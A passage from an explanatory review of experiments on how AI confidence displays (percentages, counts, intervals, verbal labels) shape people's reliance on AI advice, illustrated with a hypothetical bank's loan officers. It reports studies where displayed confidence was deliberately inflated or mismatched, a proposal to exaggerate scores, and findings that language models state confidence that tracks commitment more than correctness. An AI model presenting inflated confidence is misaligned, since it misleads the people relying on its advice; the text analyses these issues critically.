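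Yet anyone who always picked the AI's first label would have been right on 59% of the pictures, so part of the improvement may just mean that people copied the AI more often. The results for animals are a little more encouraging. Participants who saw the probabilities were right on 63% of the animals, compared with 62% for the AI's first label. On plants they were right 53% of the time, compared with 58% for the AI. Participants also rated their knowledge of animals well above their knowledge of plants. The comparison of odds would predict this pattern, since people need some knowledge of their own to know when to overrule the AI, but a lead of one point is too small to prove much.

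### When everyone sees a score

Two newer papers compare cases with high and low confidence scores, but every participant saw a score. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed their own experiments on approving loans (146 people) and screening job candidates (96 people). Participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, along with either the reasons for the particular case or a summary of how the model worked more generally.

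Cau and Spano call AI confidence the "strongest predictor of human accuracy". The odds of a correct decision were 2.83 times as high with a high confidence score as with a low one, and 1.46 times as high with the case's own reasons as with the general summary. In their fitted model, participants who read the general summary decided correctly about 49% of the time at low confidence and 73% at high confidence.

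But this analysis covers only cases where the AI was right, so making a correct decision meant accepting the recommendation. In these cases, people followed good advice more often when its confidence score was high. They may have followed bad advice more often too, which would cancel some or all of the benefit. We can't check this with Cau and Spano's analysis of wrong recommendations, because it includes only those with low confidence.

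*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered both right and wrong advice. The experiment also appears as a chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It asked 208 people to check eight claims. A language model labelled each claim true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. One group read the model's reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for its certainty, and a third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two documents of evidence before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

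Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. They were also surer of their own decisions when certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation did not significantly affect either measure.

The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. The percentage therefore couldn't help participants decide which verdicts to accept. Participants still did fairly well, accepting 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, probably mostly because of the documents. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31%.

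The percentage may not explain the whole 16-point difference in acceptance. The model's certainty came from the claims themselves, and a claim whose evidence points clearly one way may be easier for people as well as for the model. Cau and Spano's high-confidence applicants may have been easier to judge for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out because they had a group that saw no scores, and its acceptance stayed flat. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from displaying the percentage.

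The percentages in the fact-checking task were also hard to interpret, because the researchers based them on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty. If 31% were the chance that the verdict was right, a reader choosing between true and false should have picked "True". Cau and Spano's loan scores also came from entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. These scores can rank cases from less to more certain, but a user can't compare them directly with her own chance of being right.

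In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 12 ward managers and 4 nurses judged advice on shift plans and also used 30-day forecasts of care demand and staff absences. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band for its 95% prediction interval, the range meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. With the band, participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, but they found the days that needed action about as well as without it.

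Many of these participants had misread the band. When asked to name the days with the most uncertain absence forecast, they scored 0.31 on average, where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. It is therefore hard to call their drop in confidence an improvement. The researchers had also drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so there is no real forecast error to judge the new level of confidence against.

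### A score against a track record

In most of these experiments, people had little or no history with the AI. A loan officer who works with the same system for a year will see many of its recommendations turn out right or wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared the effects of an AI's stated confidence and the accuracy people had observed. According to a summary of that work in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), stated confidence influenced people's beliefs about whether the AI was correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

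Someone who uses a system once has no such record. She can't check whether 90% means nine times in ten, and if the task is new to her, she may not know her own odds either. The bank has to get the calibration right because she will never see enough cases to notice that it is wrong. It could also show her how the system has done in the past. A third version of the nurse-scheduling forecasts did this, keeping the bands and adding a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had actually happened. Average confidence rose from 3.94 to 4.44, but the change was not statistically significant. Everyone also used this version last, so practice could explain the rise.

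With long use, people can learn how accurate a confidence score is, but it takes many cases. Suppose an officer learns the outcome of 20 recommendations marked 90%. She should see about 2 errors if the score is accurate, or 6 if the system is right only 70% of the time. If she distrusts the score after 4 or more errors, she will reject an accurate score about 13% of the time and keep trusting the inflated one about 11% of the time. She would need another 20 outcomes to check each additional score. Participants in the income task saw only eight profiles in each confidence band after their practice round.

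The system's overall success rate is quicker to learn, which may be one reason it influences people so strongly. But it is the same number for every file. If Elena relied on it alone, she would know only that the AI was right 75% of the time and she was right 70% of the time, so she would always follow the AI and miss the 10 extra correct decisions she could have made with the scores.

A confidence display may keep influencing people even when the AI's track record gives them good reason to discount it. In the noisy-picture experiment, participants learned the right answer 192 times, so those with the worst classifier had plenty of chances to see how bad it was. They still changed their answers more often when they could see its confidence, though the extra choices on their screens may have caused some of this. None of these experiments followed people through weeks or months of work, where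 they might learn to ignore the score or to use it better.

The record can also be misleading. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so an officer learns whether a recommended refusal was right only if she overruled it. Suppose the AI recommends refusal at 60% confidence and Elena overrules it whenever she disagrees. If the odds worked out earlier apply to these files, the AI will be right in only about 27% of the cases whose outcomes she sees. She could reasonably conclude that the 60% was much too high, even though it was accurate.

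## Confidence that does not match accuracy

Even if a bank's screen stays the same, the confidence score on it can be wrong because the model misjudges its own reliability or because someone has altered the score. Adding 10 points to every score does less damage than scrambling the scores. The files still rank in the right order after the addition, and an officer who knew about it could subtract the 10 points. But if the bank attaches low scores to good recommendations and high scores to bad ones at random, the officer can't recover the correct ranking.

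### Labels that point the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 adults to solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted 10 of the 20 suggestions to be right, whereas people in a pilot study solved about 26% unaided. Each suggestion came with a phrase meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

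On 8 puzzles, the confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence for right suggestions and low confidence for wrong ones. On 7 puzzles the researchers reversed this, and on the other 5 they used medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the matched puzzles (95% confidence interval: 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

Fregosi and colleagues measure over-reliance, which they call automation bias, in cases where a participant started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. They compare how often people switched to a wrong answer with how often they kept the right one. They measure under-reliance, or conservatism bias, in cases where the participant started wrong and the AI was right, comparing how often people stayed wrong with how often they corrected themselves. Both measures are ratios of odds, so a value of 1 means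 the bad outcome was as common as the good one.

| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched confidence | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Mismatched confidence | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The over-reliance measure leaves out people who switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong one suggested by the AI, even though they also followed bad advice. If participants were about as good at the puzzles as the people in the pilot, most of their first answers were wrong, so the measure excludes most of the cases where the AI gave bad advice.

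In the table, over-reliance is 0.46 for both mismatched and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both matched and low-confidence advice. The figures in each pair are equal because people can only over-rely on wrong advice, and the wrong advice always had high confidence in the mismatched set and low confidence in the matched set. The under-reliance figures also fall into nearly equal pairs. So for these two measures, comparing matched with mismatched puzzles amounts to comparing high confidence with low confidence.

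The accuracy results have a similar problem. Consider a hypothetical participant who solves 26% of puzzles unaided, accepts every high-confidence suggestion and ignores every low-confidence one. If half the suggestions in each set are right, she gets all of the high-confidence half and 26% of the rest right on the matched puzzles, scoring 63%, a gain of 37 points. On the mismatched puzzles, she gets all of the high-confidence half wrong and 26% of the rest right, scoring 13%, a loss of 13 points. These changes don't measure how well she judges advice. The real participants gained 20 points on the matched puzzles and 2 on the mismatched ones, so they followed the labels only partly. Presumably some of them recognised correct solutions regardless of the label.

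In the matched set, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call this confidence "calibrated", but it is perfect discrimination, not calibration in the usual sense. A calibrated system is still wrong on one in ten of its 90% answers, and some of its low-confidence answers are right, so a real confidence score would help less.

Calibration is also a property of many answers, not one, and every participant worked with the same AI throughout. Its confidence labels were correct (high when it was right, low when it was wrong) on 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance, so nobody in the experiment used a well-calibrated system. The experiment does show that people follow a confidence label even when it gives almost no information about accuracy.

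Even the size of that effect is uncertain, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order. The researchers kept wrong or mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles to avoid early distrust. If the mismatched puzzles were harder, or came when people were tired, confidence did not cause all of the 18-point difference. The narrow confidence intervals don't account for this, because they reflect the large number of people, not the small number of puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random ordering. Showing half the participants high confidence on a puzzle and the other half low confidence would also control for differences in difficulty.

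Participants rated the advice slightly more useful on matched puzzles (2.21 on a four-point scale) than on mismatched ones (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch without being able to say what was wrong. But ratings differed much more by confidence label (2.48 for high, 1.87 for low), so a few more high-confidence suggestions in the matched set would be enough to produce the 0.12-point gap.

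### Scores ten points too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco with advice from an AI. Each participant worked with a single AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. The AI was therefore underconfident overall for the first group and overconfident overall for the third. Participants practised on 10 photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more without learning the right answers.

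Most participants thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. When asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of the 60% group and 26% of the 80% group answered correctly, which is worse than random guessing. This is unsurprising, since they had no feedback to check the AI's confidence against.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people help during practice. Participants first read a statement that their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each photograph they learned whether they had been right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own.

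| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted without help | Advice adopted with help | Accuracy gain without help | Accuracy gain with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people adopted more advice from the overconfident AI and less from the unconfident one, and both groups' accuracy improved less than that of the group with the calibrated AI. People working alone were right on about 65% of these photographs, so the calibrated group's gain of 11.9 points would have taken it to about 77%. The AI itself was right on 70%, so the group must have rejected a good deal of its bad advice. When the confidence scores were inflated, the rate at which people switched to wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%.

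With help, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI described its confidence correctly, but they had already read the answer on a page they had to keep open for at least ten seconds. Their decisions barely improved. Those with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers less often but missed more of its right ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Those with the unconfident AI showed no significant change in behaviour.

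An ideal reader who learned that the AI was underconfident would have adjusted its confidence scores upward and followed its advice more often. People seem to have concluded instead that an AI with inaccurate confidence scores was also bad at recognising cities. In both miscalibrated groups, people trusted the AI's predictions less with help than without it, although the predictions were equally accurate. For the overconfident AI, trust was 4.4 on a seven-point scale with help and 5.2 without it.

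The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took 20 points off a score of 80% would have got 60%, below her own 65%, and so had good reason to ignore the advice. The warning, the feedback and the accuracy figures were also given together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered trust. Still, a bank that knows its scores run 10 points high should probably subtract the 10 points before showing them, rather than rely on its officers to do it.

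### The case for exaggeration

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) proposes making confidence scores less accurate on purpose, because people often ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. In the first round of data, people identified the period of a painting correctly 64% of the time on their own and 76% of the time after seeing advice. In the later experiments, the advice for this task was right 90% of the time, so copying it would have worked much better. Participants did not make full use of the advice even though they knew it was about 80% accurate across each task.

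According to Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), people changed their answers far more often when advice was shown with 80% to 90% confidence than with 60% to 70%, which they tended to ignore. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite several lines of evidence that people find it hard to tell from a confidence value when to trust a prediction. If people ignore advice shown with 70% confidence, and that advice is better than what they would do alone, then showing 80% instead might improve their decisions.

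Vodrahalli and colleagues collected nearly 8,000 responses on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. People changed their answers at least slightly in about half the cases. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their answer in response to the AI's advice, and another to predict by how much. They then used the networks to simulate people's responses and searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers.

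The formula changes the displayed confidence by adjusting its odds. A confidence of 60%, for example, means odds of 1.5 to 1. The formula raises the odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant, and the search sets both numbers. In an example from the paper, the constant is about 2.72. With that constant and a power of 1, 60% becomes 80%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%, and nothing is displayed below 73%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same. Someone who knew the formula could work out the original confidence, but participants didn't know it.

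Each task had 50 new participants, half of whom saw the exaggerated scores. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all of the tasks, by about 2 to 6 points according to Stanford HAI. British participants did only two of the tasks, and exaggeration raised their accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The combined improvement for both countries was statistically significant, and it was larger on the tasks where the advice was more accurate.

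This experiment and Li and colleagues' differed in how much people could gain by accepting more advice, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues' AI was only about 5 points better than people working alone, and people who saw accurate scores were already more accurate than the AI. Participants in the painting task were far less accurate than the advice they received, so almost anything that made them accept more of it would have helped.

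Accepting advice also paid off because the "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. When that average was wrong, most individuals were probably wrong too, so a participant rarely knew enough to correct it. This matters for the two loan officers from the previous section, because Elena is good at the files on which the bank's AI is weak, while David struggles with them too. If the bank displays 60% as 80%, both will follow the AI on every file, since each expects to be right only 70% of the time. David goes from 73 correct decisions to 75, but Elena drops from 85 to 75. Telling David how often he goes wrong on the harder files would have helped him just as much without reducing Elena's accuracy.

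The most obvious objection is that the number is false. An officer who reads "80% likely to be correct" will believe something untrue about the applicant, and she may repeat it to a colleague or use it to justify a refusal. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users. They say the method is not currently suitable for practical use, and that they meant to show why designers should model how people respond to advice. Li and colleagues warn that a company that can adjust confidence to improve its users' decisions can also adjust it to steer them towards choices that harm them.

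Exaggeration may also stop working once people notice it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's behaviour would not change over time. Officers who see outcomes for long enough could notice that recommendations marked 80% are right only 60% of the time, and start discounting them. Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they might discount too much. People who knew that their AI was overconfident adopted 46% of its advice, compared with 59% for people who knew that theirs was well calibrated. If officers react the same way, they will accept less advice than they would have with accurate scores, and the bank will have trouble getting them to believe a corrected score later.

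Fregosi and colleagues say their result partly conflicts with Vodrahalli and colleagues' proposal. But the result doesn't really test the proposal, because their mismatched labels ranked the advice in the wrong order, whereas exaggeration preserves the order. An experiment that used exaggerated scores for several months and gave people feedback would be much more informative.

### Confidence that a language model states

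A designer can get a confidence score from a language model by prompting the model for one. Many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, so this is the only score available for them.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence measures in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference was 0.16 in AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two outcomes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

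This difference alone proves little, because a model that withheld every answer below some level of confidence would produce it even if its confidence were purely an estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that could be predicted from the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In the four models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would give the answer (a median AUROC of 0.64), but was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.49). So when such a model reports 90% confidence, part of that number reflects its readiness to give the answer and is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

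The stated scores still carried some information about correctness. Confidence given in labelled categories had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 in those four models, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the internal probabilities. But Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to a set of ten-option science and mathematics questions, and all four models got fewer than half of those questions right. Among models that reason before answering, the stated score did better than the internal probability in four of seven comparisons, partly because a single probability for the final answer misses doubts that arise during the reasoning.

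Users may also judge a model's confidence from the wording of its reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisiveness of that wording with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, one each from its word probabilities, its internal states and how consistently it repeated a step. The models tested generally scored between 0.64 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Prompts that asked for more faithful wording barely changed the score. The three estimates also differed from one another, so it isn't clear which one the wording should match.

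Wording that faithfully reflects a model's internal confidence can still mislead people, because that confidence may be far higher than the model's accuracy. On one set of very hard questions, a small DeepSeek model was right 6% of the time. The decisiveness of its wording averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.73.

Both papers tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their figures may not apply to the system a bank would buy today. The bank can check by running the model on past cases with known outcomes before it shows anyone a score. If recommendations with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the bank can display 80%, which also changes the model's number but makes it match the measured accuracy.

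Correcting the numbers can't improve poor discrimination, though. If recommendations marked 95% are right 72% of the time, and those marked 80% are right 68% of the time, the corrected scores will give few officers a reason to treat the two groups differently. The bank could then leave the score off the screen and tell its officers how often the system is right overall.

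## Percentages, counts of cases and intervals

A bank that has checked its system against past applications can tell its officers that a recommendation is "90% likely to be correct" or that the system was "correct on 180 of 200 similar applications". The count has more content by the equivalence test, because officers can work out the percentage from it but can't recover the count from the percentage, which could also have come from 18 applications out of 20.

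Officers can also see from the count how much evidence there is. A success rate measured on a limited number of cases depends partly on luck, and its typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases. For 180 out of 200 this is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 2 percentage points, and for 18 out of 20 it is about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate 95% of the time, runs from about 85% to 93% for the larger sample and from 70% to 97% for the smaller one.

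This can change what an officer should do. Suppose she is right on 88% of these files herself. If the system is right on 90%, she should follow it when they disagree. But if she begins with no idea how good the system is and treats every success rate as equally likely, she should estimate its accuracy by adding one success and one failure to its record. Then 180 out of 200 becomes 181 out of 202, which is still about 90%, while 18 out of 20 becomes 19 out of 22, or 86%. With the smaller record, she should trust her own judgement.

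The bank could make this correction itself and print "86%". She would then make the right choice without seeing the count, though she would still need the count to know how much a few new outcomes should change the figure.

### Real cases and imaginary ones

Much of the advice to use counts comes from medicine, where the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that they help people reason about risk. The standard example, as set out in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (2018), concerns breast cancer screening. Out of 10,000 women screened, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8%.

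In percentages, 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer get a false alarm. The answer is still 7.8%, but the reader now has to work out 80% of 1% and 9.6% of 99% before she can compare the two groups. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) cites a study by Gigerenzer and others in which only 21% of 160 gynaecologists worked out the right answer from the probabilities. After training in how to translate probabilities into counts, 87% could do it, though some of that improvement presumably came from having any training rather than from using counts.

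Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage named counts of this kind "natural frequencies" in the late 1990s, but others use the term more loosely. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), a clinical article, applies it to any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you". In 2011, one medical review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while another concluded that natural frequencies weren't the best format for presenting the benefits and harms of treatment. In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), Gigerenzer attributed the contradiction to the definitions rather than the data.

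Natural frequencies help in the screening problem because they shorten a calculation, but someone told that an AI was "correct on 180 of 200" has nothing to calculate. The 10,000 women are also hypothetical. Their counts are percentages applied to a round number, so they change the presentation without adding information. The bank's 200 applications are real, so the count also shows how many cases the accuracy figure is based on.

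*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) cites later reviews by Spiegelhalter (2017) and Freeman (2019), which argue that people need both the count and the percentage. One reason may be that large numbers are hard to read. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* (2018), between 61% and 65% of patients understood counts out of a small number, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% said they understood counts out of a large one. In "180 (90%) out of 200", the count shows the reader how much evidence there is, and the percentage saves them from having to divide.

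### "Residents like you"

Zukerman and Maruf tested a display of this sort on 86 people, after discarding 15 whose answers looked unreliable. Participants imagined a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease. They read four cases. In one, they were a 76-year-old woman who smoked 10 cigarettes a day. For each case, they guessed the outcome, read the AI's prediction and its reasons, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. Then they saw how certain the AI was and rated their acceptance again. The main measure was the change between the two ratings.

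The added information came in two versions. The percentage version gave the AI's confidence, based on its past performance ("the AI is 90% confident"). The count version repeated the 90% and added that the AI had been right about 180 (90%) out of 200 residents with, for example, the same age, blood pressure and level of triglycerides (a fat in the blood). The experiment therefore compared a percentage with a longer text that gave both a percentage and a count. The confidence was either 90% or 65%, and the number of comparable residents was either 200 or 20.

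In the between-subjects arm, 29 people saw only percentages and 28 saw only counts. In the within-subject arm, another 29 people saw the percentage, rated their acceptance, then saw the count version of the same case and rated it again.

| | Change in acceptance, between-subjects arm | Change in acceptance, within-subject arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% confidence | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| 65% confidence | −0.25 | −0.51 |
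| Percentage version | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Count version | +0.10 | +0.16 |

Confidence level clearly affected acceptance in both arms. A prediction with 65% confidence is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the drop in acceptance suggests that people who hadn't yet seen a figure had assumed a higher one.

The format made no detectable difference between the separate groups (p = 0.713, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time). When the same people saw both versions, acceptance was somewhat higher after the count, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The percentage always came first, so some of the rise could come from seeing the case a second time.

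Yet participants who saw both versions preferred the count. When asked which they would add to the explanation to help them make a better decision about the prediction, they chose the count 90 times, the percentage 10 times, and "either" or "none" the other 16 times. They also thought the count would make the explanation more complete (90 to 14) and the AI's reasoning easier to understand (85 to 17). Only 29 people took part, each answering about four cases, so the 116 answers are not fully independent, but the preference is still too lopsided to dismiss.

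The difference between the percentage and the count was much smaller among participants who saw only one version. In this between-subjects arm, participants said that the added information would help them decide better in 79% of answers about the percentage and 89% of answers about the count, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

People can therefore strongly prefer a display that doesn't change their average acceptance. They may still have used the count. A count of 180 out of 200 should reassure a careful reader, while 18 out of 20 should make the same reader more cautious, and the two reactions could cancel out across a mixture of cases. Preferring the count also doesn't mean that people would decide better with it. The experiment can't test whether either version led to better decisions, because Zukerman and Maruf chose the confidence levels and the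 numbers of residents for convenience instead of taking them from the health data.

### Twenty residents or two hundred

At first sight, participants seem to have read the counts carefully. Among the 28 people who saw only the count version, acceptance rose by 0.43 when the AI's record covered 200 residents and fell by 0.23 when it covered 20. This difference is highly significant and in the direction that sampling error would justify.

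But there are eight ways to combine two predictions (at risk or not at risk), two levels of confidence and two group sizes, and Zukerman and Maruf used only four of them so as not to tire people. Their published averages are enough to work out how much acceptance changed in each one:

| Prediction | Confidence | Comparable residents | Change in acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At risk | 90% | 200 | +0.89 |
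| At risk | 65% | 20 | −0.71 |
| Not at risk | 90% | 20 | +0.25 |
| Not at risk | 65% | 200 | −0.04 |

These numbers may have arisen because people trusted the larger group more, or because they ignored its size and cared more about the AI's confidence when the prediction was bad news. Under the second explanation, raising confidence from 65% to 90% increased acceptance by 1.6 points for "at risk" and by only 0.3 for "not at risk". Both explanations fit the four averages equally well, because this design can't separate the effect of group size from the interaction between prediction and confidence, a problem called confounding. Each combination also appeared with only one patient, so something peculiar to that patient's description might have mattered.

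The people who saw only percentages could help settle this, since they judged the same four cases without being told the group's size. If their acceptance followed the same pattern, group size couldn't be the cause. Zukerman and Maruf don't report that comparison, though they have released their data. In the within-subject arm, where people had already reacted to the percentage, the difference between 200 and 20 residents was small and not significant (p = 0.375). Showing all eight combinations would answer the question properly.

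### A count for skin cancer screening

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, also compared counts with percentages, but their cases were imaginary, like the 10,000 women. They asked 50 people, mostly students, to judge whether 15 pictures of skin marks showed cancer, before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the model's raw score as a percentage, one saw a percentage the researchers had corrected to be better calibrated, and one saw the corrected score as a count. For a score of 72%, the last group read that out of 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

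When participants had first disagreed with the AI, those who saw the count were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. In the other three groups, switching had no detectable relationship to confidence. Correcting the percentage made no clear difference, perhaps because it moved the average score by only 8 points.

Presenting confidence as a count seems to have worked here, but Cao and colleagues calculated the count oddly, taking 72% of 72 to get 51. A model that gives each of 100 pictures a 72% chance of being benign would call all 100 benign and, if well calibrated, be right on about 72. Readers could still recover roughly the right percentage by dividing 51 by 72. Anyone who compared 51 with the original 100 would get a much lower figure and see bigger differences between scores. A score of 95% becomes 90 correct out of 95, so the gap between 72% and 95% becomes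 a gap between 51 and 90. That exaggeration could be why this group responded to confidence when the others didn't.

The groups also had only about a dozen people each, and a significant relationship in one group but not in the others is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. In the heart-disease experiment, people responded readily to ordinary percentages, and acceptance in the percentage-only group rose by 0.43 at 90% confidence and fell by 0.14 at 65%.

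None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 57% of the time with the count, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 44% with no score. These differences are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.722), but each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

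Paying attention to the score wouldn't have helped much anyway, because the AI's three mistakes had raw confidences of 64%, 82% and 94%. In the last case, the AI called a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, benign. Of the 50 participants, 43 correctly identified the cancer before they saw the AI's suggestion, but only 23 did afterwards.

The count may have made people more careful when they gave the same wrong answer as the AI. In those cases, their confidence in their answer rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no score, and fell by 2.5 points if they saw the count. People who saw the count didn't feel they understood the AI's uncertainty better than people who saw percentages did.

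### A range around a best guess

When an AI predicts a quantity, such as how much a borrower will repay, an interval can show the uncertainty. "About €8,000" might become "about €8,000, with a 75% chance of being between €6,000 and €10,000". The interval adds content because nobody could work out the range from the €8,000 alone. In the parking-lot forecast, the expected temperature was the same every night, so only the range was useful.

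Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, found that advice was more persuasive when it came with an interval. Their 12 studies included 17,615 people, who predicted sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or the preferences of people in a survey. Participants then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser, with or without an interval. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the one they submitted was accurate.

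The interval increased the use of advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in 7. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points. In the largest study, on American football, people chose the model's guess 30.4% of the time without an interval and 33.1% with one.

Some of this may have been a sensible use of the new information, because an interval lets people check whether their own guess is plausible. In the survey study, the adviser might estimate that 56 out of 100 people preferred politics to sports, and give a 95% chance that the true number was between 46 and 66. When participants' own guesses fell outside such a range, the interval raised their use of the advice from 36% to 46%. When their guesses fell inside it, use of the advice dropped slightly, from 32% to 28%, which could have been chance. Eight of the 11 studies that allowed this comparison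 found a significant increase among people whose guesses were outside the interval, though Gaertig and Simmons made the comparison after the fact.

The interval also seems to have made the adviser more credible. Participants in the survey study rated the adviser's guesses as more accurate when they came with an interval, even though the guesses were the same.

In that study, people followed the advice about equally often whether they saw a 75% interval (40.6%) or a 95% interval (40.8%). Gaertig and Simmons suggest that whether an adviser acknowledges uncertainty may matter more to people than how much uncertainty there is. Their comparison doesn't really test this. For the question about politics and sports, the 75% interval ran from 50 to 62. On a bell curve centred on 56, that implies a 95% interval from about 46 to 66, which is what the other group saw. A reader who assumed a bell curve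 should therefore have seen the same uncertainty in both intervals and treated them alike. To test whether the amount matters, researchers would have to keep the stated percentage fixed and vary the interval's width.

Inaccurate intervals also persuaded people. In the survey study, the researchers randomly set each best guess to be exactly right, 5 too high or too low, or 11 too high or too low. Both intervals were wide enough to cover an error of 5, but not 11. If the five possibilities were equally likely, the "95%" interval contained the true answer only about 60% of the time. In one of the baseball studies, the adviser's predictions were random numbers. Adding an interval raised how often people chose them from 31% to 35%, although people's own predictions were closer to the truth.

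## The same accuracy stated as success or as error

A bank that has settled on a figure of 90% must still choose whether to print "90% likely to be correct" or "10% likely to be wrong." The two phrases contain the same information, but people may react to them differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and it can be large.

In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance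 that all 600 would. In this second group, 22% chose the certain programme.

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) call this risky-choice framing, because the options differ in how risky they are. They distinguish it from two other types. Goal framing promotes an action by stressing either what people gain from it or what they lose without it. For example, a clinic can say that screening raises the chance of finding a disease early, or that skipping it lowers the chance. Attribute framing describes one feature of something in positive or negative terms, such as calling the same meat 75% lean or 25% fat.

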